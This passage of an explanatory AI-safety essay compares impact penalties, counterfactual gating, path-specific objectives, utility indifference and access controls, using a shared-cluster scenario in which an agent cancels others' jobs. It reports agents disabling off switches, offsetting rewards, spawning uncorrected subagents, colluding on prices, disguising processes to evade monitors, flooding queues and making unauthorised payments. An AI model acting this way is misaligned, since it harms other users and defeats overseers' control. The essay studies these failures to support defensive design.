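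Cancelling the work one unit at a time doesn't avoid the penalty in principle, because the small changes add up. But if the total is 2.95 over 15 steps, each step changes the auxiliary value by only about 0.2. An agent that has learned its auxiliary values approximately could easily have errors of that size, and the penalty would then be mostly noise.

### Asking, tidying up and deleting results

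The same auxiliary goal also penalizes everything else the agent might do about the load. In the table, the auxiliary policy can only wait, and asking raises the per-step chance of free capacity from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Action | Value of "run a job" afterwards | Penalty | Effect on the other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6.55 | 0 | None |
| Cancel 15 units of their jobs | 9.50 | 2.95λ | They lose work |
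| Alter the load reading | 9.50 | 2.95λ | They run with little capacity to spare |
| Clear away 15 units of crashed jobs | 9.50 | 2.95λ | None |
| Ask for room | 9.05 | 2.50λ | They give up what they choose |
| Delete results that Ana saved yesterday | 6.55 | 0 | Ana loses her results |

Here AUP deters check tampering as strongly as displacement, without needing a definition of tampering. But it deters harmless clearing up just as strongly. At λ = 1, asking is worth 9.05 − 2.50, or 6.55, which is no better than waiting. The penalty depends on how much the agent's options change, which consent does not affect. Deleting Ana's saved results carries no penalty because it leaves the agent's ability to run jobs unchanged.

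Adding auxiliary goals may strengthen or weaken the penalty. If the designers add nine goals that don't depend on the load, such as answering email, the average change from cancelling falls to 0.295 and λ has to rise to 10. If they instead add the single goal "Ana's job finishes", and hers is the job that would have freed the space, the value of that goal drops from 6.55 to 0 when the agent cancels her job. The average of the two changes is then 4.75, and a λ of 0.62 is enough.

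By adding that goal, though, the designers have already specified whose work matters, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) similarly argues that all such measures can distinguish good side effects from bad ones only if designers specify what is valuable, and that designers may get this wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of its waste. It might choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen.

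The penalty also applies to the agent's ordinary work. Suppose the load is 60, the rule allows the agent's job, and the job will occupy the space for ten steps. Starting it delays the auxiliary goal and lowers its value from 9.50 to 5.99, so the penalty is 3.51λ, which is more than the penalty for cancelling Ana's job. If the agent's job is worth 10 when it starts, the agent stops running jobs altogether once λ is above 2.85. The agent still gains by cancelling Ana's job when λ is below about 0.74. This threshold is lower than before because the agent now gains less by running its own job sooner. The agent behaves as the administrators want only when λ is between about 0.74 and 2.85.

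Researchers disagree about how hard it is to find such a range. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers start with a large λ and reduce it until the agent does something useful, which lowers the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues reply that this is not always enough, because a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. On the cluster, a designer who went from 3 to 0.3 would miss the useful range. Smaller reductions would find it here, but the designer can't know in advance how small they need to be, and has to notice the harm when it happens.

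The post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that impact penalties that measure only the agent's own future options can also miss what other programs do on the agent's behalf.

### Penalties that reward interference

An impact penalty with a badly chosen baseline can itself give the agent a reason to displace people. Suppose the agent starts work at nine, when the load is 50, and its penalty uses the starting state as the baseline. By ten its colleagues have submitted their jobs and the load is 75. The value of "run a job" has fallen from 10, when the agent could start at once, to 6.55. The agent did nothing to cause this, but it incurs a penalty of 3.45λ on every step until the load falls. It could have avoided the penalty by blocking its colleagues' submissions.

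Krakovna and colleagues call this "interference" and tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish when the baseline was the starting state, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. They left it alone with either of the inaction baselines, because the customer would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

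The inaction baseline has a different flaw, which researchers call offsetting: an agent may collect a reward and then undo the result. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation as long as it stays whole. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent on the cluster might repair a fault that would have crashed Ana's job, collect its reward for the repair, and then crash the job.

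The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to offset because it compares each action only with skipping that action. But some offsetting is useful. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

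The same thing would happen if the agent paused Ana's job to make room for its own. A stepwise penalty would penalize the agent for pausing the job but give it no reason to resume it later. With the inaction baseline, the penalty would continue until Ana's job caught up, which is closer to what she would want. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. A good baseline would encourage the agent to undo the side effects of its methods but not the results of its task, and no existing baseline makes that distinction.

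Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline for comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, where an idle driver soon crashes. Compared with a crash, almost anything else the car does looks harmless.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive a penalty from a simpler idea, that side effects matter because people may want something else done afterwards in the same place. While the agent works on its present task, it also receives a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. In the basic version, the bonus is proportional to

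Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes next and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could do it from state s. Each future task is to reach some particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of its bonus that comes from tasks involving the vase.

This version gives the agent a strong reason to interfere. An empty cluster is better than a full one for almost any future job, so the agent would earn a larger bonus by clearing everybody out. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent's state s with the state s′ that would have resulted from a default policy, such as doing nothing from the beginning. In a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same results, the value of each future task becomes

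Vᵢ(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

The agent gets no extra bonus for being able to do more than it could have by default. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in such a world no policy earns a larger bonus than the default policy, so the bonus by itself never gives the agent a reason to interfere.

On the cluster, cancelling Ana's job raises the value of running a future job from 6.55 to 9.50, but the bonus uses the smaller value, which is still 6.55. The bonus therefore neither rewards nor penalises displacement, and the agent still finishes its present job sooner. Any deterrent has to come from future tasks that the agent can no longer complete because they need Ana's results. If these are a small fraction of possible future tasks, the deterrent is small.

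In the researchers' experiments, the agent without a default policy took the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. Both avoided the side effects in three other small worlds. Agents that received a bonus only for being able to return to the starting state did worse. They avoided breaking a vase, but when the task required an irreversible step, they lost the bonus regardless and pushed boxes into corners. A version that estimated the values with a neural network was less reliable. It interfered with the sushi 0.05 times per episode with the default policy and 0.64 times without the policy. In a puzzle with three boxes, it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

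The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the vase break in those cases and avoid breaking it in the other 90%, so it needs to know what would have happened this time, not on average. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but a real cluster can't. Once the agent has cancelled Ana's job, nobody can observe whether it would have finished by three o'clock.

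### Counting what other people can still do

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task bonus all measure what the agent itself can do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the reward. When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × expected future return of the others from s

The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. The agent needs a probability distribution over how valuable each state might be to the others, but it doesn't need to know who they are or what they can do. One variant counts only harm relative to the starting state, so the agent gains nothing by helping, and another considers only the worst case.

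One of their experiments closely resembles the cluster. Two agents in a grid world each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. Each agent loses a point for every step. The second agent follows fixed rules and must wait if the key is missing. The table shows the results with α₁ set to 1, in a version where the first agent receives a share of the second agent's reward while both are at work.

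| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| From about 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key takes the first agent one extra step and saves the other agent 90 points, so the first agent returns it even if it gives the other agent very little weight. Giving the other agent more weight than itself makes the first agent more generous, but the total stays at −58.

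Ana needs a larger weight because the agent gains more by displacing her. Suppose her finished job is worth 10 to her, it has a 0.1 chance of finishing on each step, and she can't restart it. Cancelling it lowers her expected value by 6.55 and raises the agent's by 2.95, so the agent waits if α₂ is above 0.45. This method also handles the earlier list of actions better than AUP did. The agent can clear crashed jobs or ask for room without a penalty, because neither hurts anybody, but it is now penalized for deleting Ana's saved results.

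The difficulty is finding out what others value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed how to estimate this realistically, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If the designers value Ana's finished job at 1 instead of 10, the necessary weight rises from 0.45 to 4.5. The method can also give an agent a reason never to finish its task, because the agent incurs the penalty for what it has done to others only when the task ends.

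An agent that cares about one person can harm another as a result. In one illustration, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them. When the acting agent gives the owner a weight of 10, it loses 50 points to build a fence, and the third agent has to take the long way round. An agent that cared a great deal about Ana might similarly stop other users from submitting jobs that would slow hers down.

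*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an earlier method, which estimates how another agent would fare from the reward the learner would get in that agent's position. The method needs no separate model of what the other agent wants, but it works only if the two want at least some of the same things. The paper presents it as a likely complement to general impact penalties, not a replacement.

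### Experiments from grid worlds to language models

In the first AUP experiments, Turner and colleagues tested an agent with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals in five tiny worlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The full method, which used a perfect model of the world for its rollouts, succeeded in all five. A version without one disabled its off switch, as expected from the analysis of delayed effects. In one world, only the version that used the starting state as its baseline interfered to stop a pallet moving towards a person. As few as five random goals prevented some side effects, which supports the idea that damage tends to affect many goals at once.

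Turner and colleagues then tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells did not affect its reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

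The experiment used a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then trained for another million steps to learn the action values for this reward, and for 3.9 million steps to learn its task with the penalty.

How much AUP reduced side effects varied between tasks. In the easiest cell-creating task, it caused 28% of the side effects that PPO caused without a penalty. With random sources of new cells, it caused 39% and earned 11% more reward. In a static world with more green cells, it caused 63% and earned less reward, and in the cell-removing task it caused three quarters. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

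SafeLife shows that the penalty can work without anyone listing what to protect. This result is weaker evidence about displacement, because green cells don't compete with the agent for capacity. Damaging them might save the agent some time, but removing them isn't a precondition for its task.

Language-model agents cause the kind of side effects these penalties target. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent did something unauthorised in 15.2% of runs, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous instructions and averaged 8.4% on the others.

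The benchmark didn't test an impact penalty, but its results suggest that a penalty based on the size of a change would miss many of the errors. Moving the wrong person's meeting changes a calendar about as much as moving the right person's. The agent needs to know which meeting the user meant and whether it has permission to move that meeting.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a penalty with the same structure as AUP on language models. Instead of auxiliary action values, they used scores from a group of overseers. The agent chooses the action with the highest

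U(s, a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step, the controller updates λ:

λ_new = λ + η × (loss − target)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. As in the Lagrangian method, λ rises after harm and falls otherwise, so nobody has to guess it in advance. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to the target or below if the default action is harmless and the overseers never give another action exactly the same score.

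This method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that records ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
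|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |

In the first game, the agent could avoid many violations without losing reward, but in the second it lost about a fifth of its reward even with the loosest target. Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, so the experiment shows how well the method controls harms that the acting model can recognise. Overman and Bayati also ran a coding test, in which the rate of harmful changes stayed close to its target.

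The adjustable penalty outperformed AUP with a fixed λ in a grid world where an agent crosses a field of animals that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. Both versions caused harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjustable one earned a total reward of 70 and AUP earned 62. The fixed penalty made the agent wait too much in winter, when there were few animals to harm.

On the cluster, a version of this method could have an overseer score each command for its effect on other users. The overseer could distinguish asking Ana from cancelling her job, which AUP with the goal "run a job" could not do. But the controller also needs to receive a loss whenever the agent displaces somebody. If the administrators record a loss only when the machine is overloaded, cancelling Ana's job counts as a harmless step, and λ falls. With a target of 5% and the η of 0.1 used in the games, λ falls by 0.005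 with each such step, so if it started at 0.8 it would reach zero after 160 steps, and the penalty would be gone.

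## Designs that remove the incentive or the means

A penalty for cancelling Ana's job has to outweigh what the agent gains by cancelling it, and that gain varies with the load, the deadline and the agent's patience. The administrators can instead ensure that the agent gains nothing from reductions in load that it causes, or remove its means of reducing the load.

### Gating on what the load would have been

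Under counterfactual gating, the agent may start its job only if the others' load would have been 60 or less had the agent done nothing. The software therefore needs an estimate of that load as well as a meter reading.

| Event | Load now | Load if the agent had done nothing | Gate based on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's job finishes | 60 | 60 | Open |
| The agent cancels Ana's job | 60 | 75 | Shut |
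| The agent asks, and Ana stops her job | 60 | 75 | Shut |
| The agent clears away 15 units of crashed jobs | 60 | 75 | Shut |
| The agent invites a colleague to run a 15-unit job | 75 | 60 | Open |

Cancelling Ana's job no longer opens the gate, so the agent has lost its main reason to cancel it. A filter condition would have let the other job start as soon as the load fell, whatever the cause. The comparison has to start from before the agent's first action, because if the software removed only the effect of the latest command, the gate would open one step after the cancellation.

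In the last row, the gate opens while 75 units are running, and the agent's job would bring the total to 95. The job needs physical room regardless of what would have happened without the agent, so the administrators have to require both the actual load and the estimate to be 60 or less. That restores some of the incentive, because the estimate in the last row already passes and the agent can open the gate by cancelling 15 units of anybody's work. The gate also covers only the start of the job, so if the job would run faster on an emptier machine, the agent can still gain by cancelling other people's work afterwards.

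Asking Ana and clearing up crashed jobs earn no credit either, because the load would have stayed at 75 without them. The administrators could soften this by comparing with something other than doing nothing. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a formal version, the policy counterfactual, in which the comparison can use any default policy. Write X for the condition, s for a possible starting state and h for everything the agent has seen and done. The designers replace X with an event Y, whose probability is

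P(Y | h) = Σ P(s | h) × P(X | s, default policy)

summed over the starting states. The agent can learn more about s, but it can't change s after the fact, so no policy raises the expected value of Y.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a robot that makes its own precondition true. The robot hands out wristbands at the door of a concert and later works at the bar, where it earns 1 for serving anyone with a wristband. It loses 1 for asking to see an ID, and 1 if humans, who check a random 1% of people, find that it made a mistake. It can expect about 0.50 per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody. To remove the incentive to do this, Armstrong and O'Rourke reward drinks according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people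 it believes are adults, though it still makes mistakes because a third of those who look old enough are under age.

On the cluster, the default policy could be to clear up crashed jobs and ask the other users for room. The estimate would then fall to 60 if Ana would have agreed to stop. But it would fall whether or not the agent asked her, so an agent that was sure of her answer could cancel her job without asking. To prevent that, the software needs a record of her actual consent.

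The estimate also needs a causal model of the cluster. A crude model would keep counting a cancelled job until its time limit. If Ana's job had run for nine of its twelve permitted hours, it would count for another three, although it might have finished in one. If she resubmits it, the meter returns to 75 and the model adds 15 for the cancelled copy. The estimate is then 90, but the load without the agent would have been 75. The model also has to account for indirect cancellations, such as when a false maintenance warning leads Ana to stop her own job.

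Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another method that avoids reconstructing what would have happened, which is to count all rewards and penalties only in the cases that a human happens to audit. They prove that the agent then behaves as if an audit were certain, provided that it can't influence which cases are audited. A fine of 20 imposed on one cancellation in ten is too weak when the reward for the job always counts. If that reward also counts only in the audited cases, the agent compares 9.5 − 20 with 6.55, both multiplied by one tenth, and waits. The audit rate no longer affects the choice, but the agent learns nothing from the nine runs in ten that aren't audited. If it found out that no audit was coming, it would have no reason to behave well or badly.

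### Excluding utility gained through the load

A path-specific objective applies a similar comparison to training, leaving the gate as it is. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* starts by dividing the world into ordinary state and "delicate" state, Z, which is hard to specify a reward for and easy to abuse. It then scores an action a by

expected utility if the agent does a, while Z develops as it would have under a default action

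In the cluster example, Z is the other users' load. Suppose the default action is to wait, and capacity frees up with probability 0.1 per step. Waiting scores 6.55, as before. If the agent cancels Ana's job, its score is still calculated using the load that would have developed if it had waited, so cancelling scores 6.55 minus whatever the agent loses by doing it. The agent therefore slightly prefers to wait, but if it loses nothing by cancelling, the two actions tie.

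In the paper's main example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent, trained with the person's position held fixed, takes the long one. In a further test, the path-specific agent chose a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the now-clear short path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. Similarly, an agent on the cluster would start its own job whether Ana's had crashed or the agent had cancelled hers by mistake.

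This method closes a loophole in short-horizon training. The agent gains nothing by cancelling Ana's job and starting its own in a single script, because the calculation keeps the load at 75 for the second half of the script.

The researchers admit an experiment generally can't identify these effects over more than one step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They suggest simulating a trusted default policy, writing a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or freezing that state at its present value. Freezing the load at 75 would be simple, but an agent trained that way would have no reason to wait for it to fall.

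Removing the incentive also protects people only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. The researchers tested this in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Path-specific training slowed the drift in readers' tastes without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Tastes still drifted, as they did somewhat even under random recommendations, because the simulated readers grow more interested in whatever they see. The cluster is also unstable in this sense, because an agent that deletes Ana's working files to free disk space kills her job even if it has no incentive to change the load.

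### Compensating the agent so that it doesn't care

Utility indifference comes from work on corrigibility, the study of how to build agents that let people correct them or switch them off. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 how to modify a utility function so that the agent is indifferent to being switched off. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists their requirements. The agent should shut down if somebody presses a shutdown button, but its utility function must not give it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. Causing the press corresponds to displacement, where the agent brings about the event that is supposed to govern it.

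The method pays or charges the agent when the event happens, so that it comes out even. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the correction as

C = V(old reward) − V(new reward)

where the first term is the best the agent could have expected if nothing had changed, and the second is what it now expects. Suppose the software checks the load once, at noon. If the gate opens, the agent's job runs at once and is worth 10. If it stays shut, the job runs in a reserved slot at night and is worth 6. The correction for an open gate is 6 − 10, or −4, so the agent ends up with 6 either way and gains nothing by cancelling jobs in the morning. After noon the 4 is already gone, so it still pays to run the job.

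The correction has to be accurate. If the designers value the night slot at 7 when it is worth 6, an open gate leaves the agent with 7, and it gains 1 by clearing the cluster. If they value the slot at 5, the agent gains 1 by keeping the cluster busy. The correction also works poorly for a job that can run only through the gate. Without a night slot, a closed gate is worth nothing, so the correction takes away the whole 10 and the agent has no reason to wait rather than give up.

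Indifference is easy to upset even when the numbers are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a naive version doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to avoid the shutdown button, and that a slight side benefit can be enough to make the agent avoid it. If cancelling Ana's job also made the night run a little faster, the indifferent agent would cancel it. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the agent also neither gains nor loses by deleting the correction. They suggest multiplying the second term by slightly less than 1, so that deleting the correction would leave the agent worse off. But at 0.99, in the noon example, an open gate is worth 6.1 and a shut one 6, which gives the agent a small reason to open the gate again.

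An indifferent agent also has no reason to prepare. Suppose its job is worth only 7 at noon unless it copies its data beforehand, which lowers its total by 0.5. If it skips the copying, the correction shrinks from −4 to −1 and the total is still 6, so it doesn't copy. *Human Control* (2023) describes a more serious version of this problem. An indifferent agent doesn't prepare for an instruction to shut down, and may build subagents that would ignore one. The cluster agent could leave a script running that cancels the largest job whenever the load exceeds 60, and the correction wouldn't apply to the script. *Human Control* does prove that the method works in a weak sense, under assumptions that include a vigilant human and caution that has no downside.

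*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a related approach, in which the agent acts as if the event were certain not to happen, and notes that Armstrong showed the two approaches to be equivalent in a sense. An agent that acts as if the gate will never open also has less reason to prepare for it to open.

### Short horizons

Training an agent to optimize only for the next step can remove its incentive to displace Ana, but it also removes its incentive to ask her for room or join a queue, because the benefits of those actions also come later. In the earlier calculation, asking raised the value of waiting from 6.55 to 9.05, and a one-step learner would get no credit for that increase.

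MONA, the method tested on the block-pushing agent, restores some of this by adding an overseer's judgement of how useful each action looks. The overseer can give a high score for asking and a low one for cancelling. But the agent learns only plans whose early steps the overseer can recognise as useful, so it may miss a better schedule that nobody thought of. Someone also has to make these judgements or train a model to make them. If the overseer approves of anything that lowers the load, the agent will learn to cancel jobs one approved step at a time. Without an overseer, a zero horizon can prevent learning altogether, as it did for the internet sender Aurora.

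Selection between learners can also bring the incentive back, even when each learner is given a short horizon. Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to move learners between environments. "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" tested this on a news recommender. Moving the learners slowed learning at first, so readers' tastes drifted less. It later made the recommender more accurate, and by the end tastes had drifted further than without the remedy.

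### Taking away the commands

On a real cluster, the administrators can often make displacement impossible without removing the incentive for it. The first step is an authorisation check, where the server refuses to cancel or change a reservation unless the request comes from its owner or somebody with authority over it. This would have stopped the agent that removed another person from a gym waiting list. It wouldn't have stopped an agent from booking earlier than the rules allow, which needs a separate check on the server. It also doesn't stop an agent from persuading people to cancel their own reservations.

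An isolated workspace gives each agent its own files and its own view of running processes. Enforced isolation would have kept Anthropic's mathematics agents from killing other agents' processes, because they couldn't have reached them. The agents would still have competed for the same allowance of requests.

Isolation helps less when agents share the task itself, like the backend in Anthropic's migration experiment. One agent reasoned that its root access, the highest level of permission, would let it revoke the others' rights. Without root access, the agents couldn't have locked each other out, but they could still have kept replacing each other's versions because someone still had to decide which language the backend should use.

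A lease is a right to use capacity for a fixed time, and a quota limits how much one account may hold or request. Both work only if a scheduler outside the agent's control grants them. They would have suited the job queue that Anthropic's agents flooded with 2.4 million requests, about 20,500 for every job accepted. At 30 requests a second, a single agent would take about 22 hours to send that many. With a quota of one request a minute, it could have sent only about 1,300 in that time. Numbered places in the queue would have been better, because asking again wouldn't move an agent forward. The quota also has to apply per user, not per agent, or an agent can multiply its share by starting copies of itself.

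A guaranteed place makes the biggest difference to an agent with a deadline. With ten steps left and a 0.1 chance of capacity at each, waiting was worth 6.51. A place reserved for the tenth step is worth the full 10, so the agent gains nothing by displacing anyone. For an agent that discounts by 5% a step and has no deadline, the reservation is worth slightly less than waiting for capacity, 5.99 against 6.55, because capacity sometimes opens up before the tenth step. That agent would still gain by cancelling jobs if it could, so the administrators need the authorisation check as well.

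Logs that attribute each change in load to an account help people find out sooner what an agent did, but they don't block it. OpenAI discovered 91 days late that its research model had paid a fee from a stranger's wallet. A daily review of the model's commands could have revealed the payment within a day. Since the incident happened in training, OpenAI could then also have withheld the reward for that run.

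The log has to record which account issued a command, because agents can lie about who they are. In the migration experiment, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as "typescript" so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised a script for killing processes as a system health monitor. Anyone relying on a log of the names that programs report would have blamed the wrong agent or no agent at all.

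### Telling agents what to do

People writing access rules have to anticipate each command, while a single instruction can cover them all, such as "other people are using this cluster, so don't stop their work". The migration agents were given no such instruction, and those that made peace did so after recognising that the others were following conflicting instructions. This suggests that telling them at the start would have helped, but not how much, because the agents that worked it out may also have been the more cooperative ones. Running the same 120 episodes with one added sentence would measure the effect.

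Anthropic did vary the instructions in another experiment, in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the teams, and a third made one agent the chief executive. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model had more effect on how the agents worked together. In swarms of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared a good deal of work and still completed most of their changes.

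All these swarms had a forum for discussion, so a forum isn't enough by itself. It can also harm people who aren't in it. When Anthropic gave three to eight competing sellers a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with a forum on the cluster might likewise divide the capacity among themselves and leave Ana, who isn't an agent, with none. They might also lie about how urgent their jobs are. In a test where one of four sources sometimes lied, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% correct decisions as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

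Giving the agent a way to ask a person is safer, provided that it takes the answer seriously. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that an agent has a reason to do so if it is unsure what people want, because it can treat a refusal as evidence about that. *AGI Safety Literature Review* adds that such an agent may ignore the human if it expects the human to choose badly. An agent that thought Ana was being unreasonable might therefore ask, hear no, and cancel her job anyway. The best measurement on current models is by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who found that models gamed specifications less, but still did so, when they had a legitimate way to give up.

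Some developers are writing such rules for all their models. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026), the code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task, and forbids models to use deception, collusion or other means to escape human control. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

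That rule plainly forbids the cluster agent from raising the limit from 60 to 75, but it's less clear about cancelling Ana's job. The agent has permission to use the command, and the load really does fall to 60, which satisfies the rule about the load. A model would have to recognise that it was defeating the rule's purpose, and the agent at the gym may have seen nothing to work around, since the booking system accepted the cancellation. The wording "Fail the task before stopping anyone else's work without their consent" would be harder to misread, though it covers only one kind of harm.

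There are no results yet for Microsoft's code of conduct. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that Microsoft was not yet using the code in training and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide its models from 2027. A test of the code should include tasks that the agent can't finish honestly, because a model that can always wait for capacity never has to accept failing the task.

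### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it assumes | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual gate | A causal model of the load without the agent | Opening the gate by displacement | No credit for asking or clearing up |
| Path-specific objective | A simulator, and a load that other actions rarely disturb | Learning to use the load as a means | Accidental harm |
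| Utility indifference | Accurate values for both outcomes | Gaining from the change itself | Poor preparation, scripts without the correction |
| Short-horizon training | An overseer who can judge each step | Plans that displace now and gain later | Useful long plans, single scripts that do both |
| Authorisation checks | Clear ownership | Cancelling other people's reservations | Persuasion |
| Isolated workspaces | Tasks that can be separated | Killing or overwriting neighbours' work | Conflicts over one shared object |
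| Leases and quotas | A scheduler the agent can't alter | Queue flooding, lost places | Idle reserved capacity |
| Attribution logs | Reliable account records, and somebody to read them | Long concealment | The first incident |
| Instructions and codes | A model that recognises the case | Potentially any kind of displacement | Uncertain compliance |

Access controls are the natural place to start on a cluster, because they need no model of what would have happened otherwise and they work on an agent whose training nobody can inspect. Administrators can reserve counterfactual estimates for agents that must be able to stop other people's jobs, such as a maintenance agent.

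A self-driving car on a motorway influences other drivers simply by driving, so engineers can't remove that influence by revoking a command. They could instead train the car with a path-specific objective that holds the other driver's speed at what it would have been if the car had stayed in its lane. The car would then never rely on another driver braking for it. But in dense traffic it would also wait at the end of its lane for a gap that might not come. Researchers began modelling other drivers' reactions because of this defensive behaviour.
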